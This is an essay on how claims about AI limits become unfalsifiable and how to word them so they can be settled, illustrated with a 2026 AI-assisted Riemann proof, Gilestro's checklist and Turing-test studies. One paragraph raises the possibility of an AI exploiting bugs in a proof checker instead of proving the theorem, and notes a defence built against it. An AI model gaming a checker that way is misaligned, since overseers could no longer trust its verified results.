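# Claims about what AI cannot do: why they become unfalsifiable and how to write ones that can be settled

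## What a claim about an AI limit says, and what could refute it

A limit claim is a statement that artificial intelligence, or some kind of it, cannot do something now, by a certain date, or ever. Researchers, critics and investors often make such claims, and other people plan around them. Some turn out right and some wrong, but many are worded too loosely for anyone to tell. Enthusiasts are often no more careful when they predict what AI will do.

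A July 2025 remark by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, shows the difficulty. That month several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, and few mathematicians had expected it so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Litt called the result immensely impressive. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, he also asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered, "Obviously not." The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that sixteen months after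 Litt's remark, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

Whether Litt was wrong depends on how his remark is read. The word "clearly" makes it a claim about the evidence in July 2025, and read that way it was probably true. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that just before the proof came out, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for a proof with AI's help. If they could not foresee the proof in the autumn of 2026, it was hardly clear in July 2025 that one was coming. A looser reading takes Litt to have hinted that a proof was a long way off, and on that reading events went against him. But he gave no date or probability, so a reader can take him to have meant one year or twenty.

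Litt was urging caution rather than competing as a forecaster, so none of this is a criticism of him. He pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed what he thought were obstacles, including long-term planning and a lack of training data, and added that some or all of them might be overcome soon or might already have been. He has also revised his views in public. By February 2026 he expected to lose a bet he had made on AI and research mathematics, as he wrote in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

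Some of Litt's later claims include numbers and are much easier to score. On a podcast from the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, he gave about a 15% chance that one of the existing approaches to the Riemann hypothesis would work out within ten years. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Six were open at the time. Litt expected people or machines to solve perhaps one of the six in the coming decade, or none, and predicted that an AI would solve none of them "autonomously". Two were solved before the end of the year, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI solved in September, so his first expectation was wrong. Whether the second prediction was also wrong depends on what counts as "autonomously", which Litt gave no test for.

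### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper set out this idea in a 1935 book that he later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Popper wanted to know what separates a science such as physics from myth or metaphysics. He thought that agreement with the facts could not be what separates them, because a theory that is flexible enough agrees with any facts.

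Popper's favourite contrast, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, was between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's mechanics predicted that the sun would shift the apparent positions of nearby stars by different amounts, so Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during the 1919 eclipse had to contradict at least one of them. For Freud, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save it. A Freudian can explain the first act as repression and the second as sublimation, the redirecting of the same urge to a better end. The theory is compatible with both acts, so neither can count against it.

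Claims about AI limits can become unfalsifiable. If someone holds that a model's wrong answers show it does not reason, and that its right answers show only how well it imitates reasoning, then no answer the model gives could count against the claim.

Popper thought unfalsifiable claims could still be meaningful and useful. On his account, Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun at first made no prediction that could have failed, and it became testable when later astronomers worked out how to test it. An unfalsifiable claim about an AI limit may likewise be true, and someone may yet find a way to test it.

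### Never, some day, and by a date

The evidence that could refute a claim that AI cannot do X depends largely on the timeframe the claim gives, if any. In the table, X is a task that everyone can recognise when it happens, which is a generous assumption.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will never do X | One case of AI doing X | No observation |
| AI will some day do X | No observation | One case of AI doing X |
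| AI will not do X by date D | One case on or before D | D passes without a case |

The first two rows follow a pattern that Popper used against his opponents. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. "Unicorns exist" is the reverse, because one unicorn would prove it, but failing to find one here doesn't rule out one somewhere else. "Never" covers every future year as "all swans" covers every swan, so only a mathematical proof that the task is impossible could establish it in advance. "Some day" is like the unicorn claim, because a machine that has failed so far may still succeed later. Someone who said twenty years ago that a machine would some day prove the Riemann hypothesis took no risk, because no later date could show the prediction to be wrong.

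Suppose one person bets that AI will never do a certain task, and another bets that it will some day. The bet pays out only if AI does the task, so the sceptic can lose but never win, despite having made the bolder claim in Popper's sense. Setting a deadline fixes this, because both sides then know when they will have an answer.

Few people who doubt that AI can do something have a particular year in mind, so the year they name under pressure may be close to arbitrary. Litt told Epoch AI that his five-year figures rested mainly on "vibes". He joked that in AI forecasting five years means soon, and anything longer means somewhere between five years and never. A dated claim can also turn out true or false by only a week, and the result is then weak evidence about the deeper belief behind it. Even so, a dated claim is the only one of the three that can be either confirmed or refuted.

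### What else a test assumes

Even a dated claim cannot be tested on its own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine, argued that to get a prediction from a hypothesis, scientists must also assume that their instruments work, that nobody has made a mistake, and that no unknown cause is interfering. When the prediction fails, they can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to determine which.

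Astronomers faced this problem in the early nineteenth century, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They used the size of the error to work out where another planet should be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this was legitimate because the new assumption led to a prediction that could have failed.

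For AI, the bundle includes assumptions about the test, the model and the help it received. In August 2026 Anthropic described how a member of its staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. "Claude cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis" follows from that failure only if better instructions, more time or a skilled partner would have made no difference. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and a failure after little elicitation is weak evidence of a limit. The broader claim that "AI cannot" prove it also assumes that no other model would do better. Three months later, a mathematician and Claude proved the hypothesis together.

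Reported successes also rest on assumptions. The model may have seen the answer in its training data (contamination), a person may have supplied the hard step, or the checker may have accepted a wrong answer. The last risk is relevant to Alpöge's proof, which came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Eight days before the proof's release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, set out four questions to ask before treating "checked in Lean" as a guarantee.

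The first question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. The post gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Mismatches between paper and code are not rare. OpenAI had released a large batch of mathematical results in October, 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The second question is whether the code compiles, and compiling the largest proofs takes a very powerful machine.

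When Alpöge's proof appeared, volunteers worked through all four points within a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports the results. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof itself.

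The remaining possible source of error was the checking programs. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in these programs during 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do so unprompted, but he wrote a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and the volunteers ran it on Alpöge's code. Even this guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. A doubter can always question another underlying assumption, so at some point the people involved have to agree to stop.

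### Evidence that falls short of refutation

Most evidence about AI refutes nothing. It makes a claim somewhat more or less believable, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. To find it, take the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and divide by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence bears on the claim only if these two probabilities differ. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves belief where it was. The ratio multiplies the odds:

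odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone in August 2026 thinks it 80% likely, or 4 to 1, that AI will not help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027, and then hears that Claude has tried and failed. If the claim is true, failure was certain. If it is false, a single early attempt would still have failed perhaps nine times in ten (the figure is only for illustration). The failure was therefore 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them from 4 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1, or from 80% to about 82%, so the failure is real but very weak evidence for the claim.

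In the same attempt, Claude also raised a lower bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That may have been a fair judgment of the mathematics, but what AI would do next was a separate question. Suppose an advance of that size was twice as probable if a proof was near as if it was not. The ratio for the sceptical claim is then one half, so odds of 4 to 1 in its favour fall to 2 to 1. People can and should question the "twice", which is at least a definite estimate to argue about.

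An observation refutes a claim in the extreme case where the ratio is zero, meaning the claim gave that observation no chance of happening. For Freud's theory, as Popper saw it, the ratio is 1 whatever people do. No observation can refute "AI will some day do X", but a century of well-funded failure would be evidence against it, because such failure would be more probable if the claim were false. The claim is therefore more testable than the table might suggest.

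Forecasts stated as probabilities need the same treatment. According to Williams, before the proof, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One was solved, but that does not refute them, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The result does favour a forecast of 50% over theirs by a factor of five.

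### Settling a question

People who want an answer they will all accept need resolution criteria, a judge and a resolution source in place beforehand. Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which a forecasting question or a bet settles as yes or no. The judge is the person or panel who decides whether the facts meet those conditions. The resolution source is the publication, leaderboard or dataset from which the judge reads the answer. The Riemann proof had rough equivalents of all three, with the four questions as criteria, the Lean and Mathlib communities as judge, and the output of the proof checkers as source. That is a large part of why such a long and strange result caused so little dispute over its correctness.

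The wording of limit claims matters in December 2026 because other disputes started at once. Forecasts that looked sober in October are out of date, and people are rushing to replace them. On one real-money market, the chance that P versus NP (the question whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve) would be answered before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction. Williams raised the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. Two days after the proof, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made a new limit claim in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, writing that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it "on its own". Alpöge's own account gives Marcus some support. Alpöge chose the two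 ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting, and he wrote that Claude left him far behind only after that. Marcus and his critics could agree on all these facts and still disagree, because nobody had said beforehand how much help "on its own" allows. The Riemann hypothesis can no longer settle the dispute, because the proof is public and later models will have been trained on it. Another open problem could settle it if both sides first agreed on what a person may tell the model.

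## How to tell whether a qualifier has put a claim out of reach of evidence

Marcus's "on its own" is a qualifier, a word or phrase that narrows a limit claim. Many claims need one. Adding "safely on an icy road" to "AI cannot drive", for example, turns a claim too crude to be worth testing into one that can be tested. But people also add qualifiers after someone finds a counterexample, and some of those make the claim impossible to test.

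The classic example comes from the philosopher Antony Flew. In *Thinking about Thinking* (1975), he imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in the English town of Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later, the paper reports that Angus MacSporran has done even worse in Aberdeen. The reader should give up his claim or weaken it to one about most Scots, but he says instead that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

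Adding a qualifier can make a claim about AI harder to test. Suppose someone says that a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce text, cannot multiply two five-digit numbers. A run of correct answers would count against this claim. Then a model gets fifty such problems right, and the speaker replies that it is not *genuinely* multiplying. Correct answers no longer count against the claim, and the speaker hasn't said what would. The new claim rules out less than the old one, and perhaps nothing, but a listener may not notice that the claim has changed.

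Changing a claim in this way is legitimate if people can apply the qualifier without first knowing whether it would rescue the claim. Suppose someone says that all fish breathe through gills, hears that whales have lungs, and answers that whales aren't really fish. That is a good answer, because whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young, which anyone can check without mentioning lungs. MacSporran's conduct, by contrast, is the only reason anyone has for doubting that he is a true Scotsman. Palomar College's *No True Scotsman* likewise identifies the fault as using a mere stipulation to exclude counterexamples that people can observe. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew’s No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, adds that the move may be legitimate when the speakers are discussing how to define or classify something.

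### Degree, process and essence

One way to test any qualifier is to describe two systems that differ only in whether they meet it, and ask what observation would tell them apart. How easy it is to find one depends on what the qualifier is about.

A degree qualifier concerns how well, how often or how widely a system does a task, as in "a language model cannot *reliably* multiply five-digit numbers". If one system gets 90% of such problems right and another gets 99%, a hundred problems should produce about ten errors from the first and about one from the second, so counting errors is enough to tell them apart. The usual problem is that nobody has said what percentage counts as "reliably", so the standard can rise as models improve.

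The threshold a claim sets can also be unreasonable. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) reviewed a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who held that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable. Rapaport suggested asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall than people do.

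A process qualifier concerns how the system gets its result, as in "a language model cannot multiply *by working through the steps*; it only recalls answers." A system that calculates and one that remembers could get the same score on a test. Testing them on longer numbers should separate them, and so should examining their working. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues did both with GPT-4 and two older models. The models were perfect on one- and two-digit numbers but got hardly any four- or five-digit problems right. The team then trained GPT-3 further on almost all problems up to four digits by two, and it did nearly perfectly on those examples but poorly on new ones. Even when the final answer was right, the steps leading to it could be completely wrong. Those models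 are long out of date, but the complaint about process was good because it predicted where they would fail.

Process qualifiers vary in strictness. Rapaport says that one system *simulates* another's behaviour if it computes the same outputs by any method, and *emulates* it if it also uses the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. Landgrebe and Smith argued that only a software emulation of the human brain could match human intelligence, and that nobody can build one. Rapaport replied that many AI researchers, if not most, aim for simulation. Even emulation, the stricter standard, can be tested. For example, two sorting programs may always return the same list but slow down at different rates as the list grows, in which case we can distinguish them by timing them.

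An essence qualifier names an inner quality that the speaker says the system lacks, whatever it does, as in "a language model cannot multiply *with any real grasp of number*." In this case, both imagined systems solve problems of any length, explain the method, find the mistakes in a child's homework and pick up arithmetic in a new base. They also have the same internal workings, but only one has a real grasp of number. If the speaker can't name an observation that would distinguish them, the likelihood ratio is always 1, as Popper thought it was for Freud's theory, and no evidence can bear on the claim.

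The only way to find out whether a qualifier such as "really" leaves a claim testable is to ask the speaker what it means, because the same word can mean "more than nine times in ten", "by calculating", or something no one could detect. A speaker who answers that a system with a real grasp of number would notice when a problem makes no sense has made a prediction that anyone can check. Another might answer that the difference lies inside the network, where nobody yet knows how to look, and that claim is untested but could become testable. Enthusiasts who say that a model "truly understands" need to explain what they mean too, since a quality that makes no observable difference is as hard to establish as to rule out.

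### Gilestro's checklist

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro (2026) argues that much scepticism about AI depends on qualities of this sort. In the trap, someone decides in advance that a certain kind of being lacks an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the doubter calls it imitation and keeps the original view. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insect cognition, thinks people have made the same mistake about animals and about other people.

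One of Gilestro's cases is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused her work because they did not believe she had written it, and eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her before vouching that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". In Gilestro's reading, no poem could have overturned this denial. He is probably right about Jefferson's prejudice, but Jefferson also called the poems "below the dignity of criticism", a judgment of their quality that readers can dispute by reading them.

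Gilestro offers seven questions for detecting the trap. In the May 2026 version, a bad answer to any of the first three is enough to diagnose it, while bad answers to the other four count only as part of a pattern.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | Nothing would, or each test stops counting once AI passes it |
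| Invisible absence | Do you say that something unobservable is missing? | The sceptic grants that the outputs match and denies the "essence" |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is? | The conclusion would be the same whatever the evidence |
| Consistency | Would you hold people to this standard? | Machines face a stricter standard than people or animals |
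| Goal-post | Did you change the criteria after AI met them? | Yesterday's accepted benchmark is today's trivial one |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works, or to what it does? | The sceptic dismisses good performance because of the process behind it |
| Contamination | Do you count learning against it? | Training data disqualifies a machine, but schooling does not disqualify a person |

Dividing the questions into two groups is an improvement. In the February version, Gilestro gave all seven the same standing and treated any argument that failed several as a rationalisation, so the mechanism question would have counted against every process qualifier, including Dziri's well-supported one. In the May version, Gilestro accepts that an objection to a mechanism can be sound in a particular case.

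It adds what Gilestro calls the concession test. The sceptic imagines that AI keeps improving as it has for five years, until it matches or beats human experts on new problems and its internal workings look ever more sophisticated. The sceptic then says at what point they would concede. A good answer is a test that someone could run, that would also count as evidence for a person or an animal, and that the sceptic commits to beforehand. Gilestro does not object to unobservable things as such. Nobody sees an electron, but assuming that electrons exist changes the results physicists expect.

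Gilestro scored nine arguments with the checklist, and all nine fail the falsifiability question. He included no argument that passes, and no second person did the scoring, so we don't know how well the questions separate good scepticism from bad. In the text, he does find no fault with several sceptical positions, such as the view that words mean nothing to a system that has never had a body, provided its holders don't use it to deny what the system can do. His argument also depends partly on his own definition of intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments. Anyone who accepts that definition must count a sufficiently capable system as intelligent. Gilestro says he is only asking his opponents to make their rival definitions equally precise, which is a fair request.

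### A disputed study of news ratings

The checklist only works if the case it is applied to has been read correctly, and one of Gilestro's nine cases is easy to check. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with the experts 85 to 97% of the time while untrained people did no better than chance, yet the researchers called the models' success "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro asks what would count as evidence of judgment if such agreement does not.

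The study's 85 to 97% figure covers only the sites that NewsGuard calls unreliable, a restriction that Gilestro stated in February and dropped in May. GPT-4o mini also labeled 32% of the reliable sites as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 35%. Across both groups of sites, GPT-4o mini was right between 76% and 82% of the time.

The comparison with people comes from a separate and much smaller experiment. Fifty volunteers in Rome each rated six Italian news sites, and software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not among the six models, followed the same procedure. On the 27 sites that both groups rated, the volunteers' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable site but did badly on the reliable ones, and rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted. Rejecting every site would also catch all the unreliable ones, so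 this is weak evidence that the agents judged better than the volunteers.

Loru and colleagues also had evidence about process. When they gave the models only a site's web address, Gemini's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models may have been recalling each outlet's reputation and making little use of the page. This claim passes the two-systems test because a system that judges the page should cope with a site too new for anyone to have written about, or a respected newspaper whose new owner has filled it with invented stories, while a system that recalls reputations should do badly on both. Loru and colleagues did not test such cases, but doing so would answer Gilestro's question.

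Gilestro's charge of a double standard is better supported. The volunteers and the agents both ranked factual accuracy first among the criteria for a reliable site. Loru and colleagues took this as a likely sign of deliberate reasoning in the volunteers and of learned word associations in the agents, even though the volunteers' ratings were no better than chance. Like professional fact-checkers, the agents also gave weight to whether a site discloses its owner, which the volunteers mostly ignored.

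The wording of the sceptical claim also varies. In their abstract, Loru and colleagues say that the models "may rely" on word associations. (Gilestro quotes the phrase without the "may".) In their conclusions, they say that the models do work this way, without "genuine contextual interpretation". A later paper on the same idea, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that language models are "not epistemic agents". In Scientific American, one of the researchers behind the term wrote, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." A study of news ratings can support the cautious version or count against it. It is hard to see what evidence could count against the last one, because even a model that rated every site perfectly would, on this view, only be correlating.

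### Arguments that grant the performance

Some of the best arguments against machine understanding don't depend on how well machines perform. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes according to the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He argued that a computer has nothing he lacks, since it too only follows rules for handling symbols. He concluded that running a program, however good, cannot be enough for understanding.

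A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man inside does not. Gilestro thinks this largely defuses the argument, because people understand things even though no single neuron does. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, yet still have no idea what any of the characters mean. Philosophers still disagree about whether this response works. Searle's argument grants the machine perfect answers from the start, so it gives forecasters no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything, and a machine's success cannot refute it.

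In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that stores every sensible conversation of, say, an hour and picks each reply from the list. It would converse like a person, but almost everyone agrees that it would not be intelligent. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. His example resembles the previous one, but his claim is about process and passes the two-systems test for two reasons. An engineer could open the machine and find the list, and the machine would have no reply once the conversation ran past an hour.

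Nobody could build Block's imagined machine, which picks its replies from a stored list of every sensible conversation. If a speaker had ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't undermine Block's point about what intelligence is, but it does mean sceptics can't accurately describe real models as giant lists. Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from. It can't have stored all of that text, though it may well have memorised particular passages and test questions.

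The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller combined a claim about meaning with a prediction. They defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and held that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn it. In their 2020 story, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and begins answering in place of one of them, though it has never seen anything the words refer to. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would have nothing useful to say.

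Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like the islander's, so the octopus example did badly as a forecast about language models. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that these models learned from far more than the octopus had, including many pages about bears and, in many cases, pictures and people's ratings of their answers. The thesis about training on form alone could therefore still be true, and a good answer about sticks is not evidence against their definition of meaning.

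Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology at Yale, described AI in 2023 as "agency without intelligence". He argues that intelligence requires working with meanings, and that language models work on the statistical structure of text, not its meaning, so they have no intelligence, however well they perform. Gilestro objects that the premises already contain the conclusion, and that Floridi names no observation that would show a model to be working with meanings. Gilestro offers to withdraw the objection if someone supplies such an observation.

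Floridi's distinction between the ability to get things done and understanding has merit. People readily see minds where there are none, and a reader who takes fluent prose as a sign of comprehension may trust it too far. The distinction guards against that, and it sets no limit on what AI may become able to do. But in 2023 Floridi also supported his view by pointing to the models' mistakes in simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Models have since overcome both limitations and the thesis has not changed, so it evidently did not depend on them.

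The most useful sceptical argument is that a model may be like a student who has memorised last year's answers and will fail when the teacher changes the questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested common sense by asking what "it" refers to in sentences such as one about a fallen tree, a damaged roof and the need to get "it" repaired. Models could do well because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. Ananya reports that when researchers altered the sentences until they made no sense, the language model RoBERTa still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so something other than common sense was helping it choose.

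Gilestro replies that doctors and chess players also rely on patterns they can't explain, and that anyone who suspects a model of failing on new cases should test it on new cases. This reply does more to show why the everyday argument is worth having than to rebut it. A sceptic who makes that argument predicts where the model will fail, and the prediction is wrong if the model succeeds there.

Searle's and Floridi's central claims, and Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, are about mind or meaning. They don't predict how a machine will perform, and no performance was meant to settle them. They may be true, and they may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a machine can be wronged or whether to trust what it says. But Searle's argument can't reassure a translator who wants to know whether AI will take over the work, because the room he imagines already answers in flawless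 Chinese.

### Whether it works as people do, and what it will be able to do

The same division appears in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog in June 2022. The debate was about GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. The psychologist Steven Pinker began by separating a scientific question, whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, from an engineering one, whether making such models bigger is the way to build better AI. The answers can differ because a machine can match or beat a natural system while working in another way, as aeroplanes do.

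Some of Pinker's evidence on the scientific question did not depend on the model's mistakes. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Children also need people and things around them to learn from, and their baby talk is nothing like the output of a half-trained model. These facts don't predict what a larger model will be unable to do, and later models' successes don't make them less true.

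Pinker went further on the engineering question and fared worse. He doubted that bigger models would avoid the silly blunders critics kept finding in GPT-3. He also said that nobody used it to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show it off, and he blamed its lack of any way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for all three. Aaronson expected the engineering question to become much clearer by the end of the decade. Among other things, he wanted to find out whether language models would produce original mathematical proofs, which they were doing by 2026.

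Pinker's demand for definitions applies to enthusiasts as well. He complained that most accounts of "general intelligence" are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or close to magic. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition but offered an example of what would count. An AI that knew the physics Einstein knew in 1904, and thought as he did but a thousand times faster, should find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker answered that current AI does not think the way Einstein did, which was by picturing physical scenes and manipulating equations. That may be true, but a system that derived relativity by another method would still have done what Aaronson described.

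## How to tell a justified change of test from an evasion

A sceptic can also protect a limit claim by keeping its wording and changing the test. When a machine passes, the sceptic replies that the test never measured intelligence and proposes a harder one. People call this moving the goalposts. The charge is sometimes fair, but some tests do turn out to measure less than expected.

### The AI effect

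Once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to play good draughts or solve a simple problem, critics answered that this was not thinking. Anyone who took Tesler's remark as a definition could always deny that machines are intelligent, because each task a machine managed to do would no longer count.

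Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. He changed his mind in 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match in 1997 and could do nothing else. Chess had been a stand-in for thinking, and it suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Hofstadter's change of mind was justified, although it resembles the AI effect, because Deep Blue showed that a program could win at chess without general ability, and he said openly that he had been wrong.

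People then turned to Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Hut was off by about eighty years, but everyone could see his error because he had picked a test that a machine could pass and given a rough date.

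### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four of them as judge. The judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Some models received only a short instruction to pass as human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and writes very short messages. The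 table gives the share of 1,023 games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

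The test included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check whether the judges were paying attention. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would have scored about 50%. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's result either, since judges correctly picked the real person over it only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%.

Scientific American observed that passing the Turing test barely made the news, and some philosophers said that it proved little. When the subject came up again in February 2026, Tim Maudlin made much the same objection as Ned Block in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He added that people had pointed this out "from the beginning". Such objections are old. Block's imagined machine dates from 1981, and Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that human judges are too easily fooled to Keith Gunderson in 1964. Jones and Bergen's *Does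 GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" two years before their own positive result. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 passed in at most 49.7% of games, while people passed in 66%.

Only people who objected to a test before a model passed it can cite that objection to dismiss the result. It doesn't excuse someone like Floridi, who had counted the models' failures at the test against them. If failing a test makes a claim more probable, passing it must make the claim less probable, by the arithmetic of likelihood ratios. Someone who used the failures as evidence can't call the test worthless after a pass without also giving up that evidence. People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts are often unfair for a similar reason, because they compare what one sceptic said in 1990 with what a different sceptic says now.

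The experiment supports the old objection. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, so the test does not rank machines by intelligence. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. A partner's not knowing something was one of the better signs that it was human. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. They doubted that tricks of style could explain the whole result, since the model had to seem more human than an actual person in each game.

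Anyone who had said that no machine could pass for a person in a short chat was therefore wrong. A sceptic may still want a harder version, and Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert judges or prizes for being right. A sceptic who says "Experts with an hour and a cash prize will pick out the machine nine times in ten" is making a new claim that could fail, while one who says only "The Turing test was never a real test" is not predicting anything.

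### Why tests wear out, and Lakatos's rule

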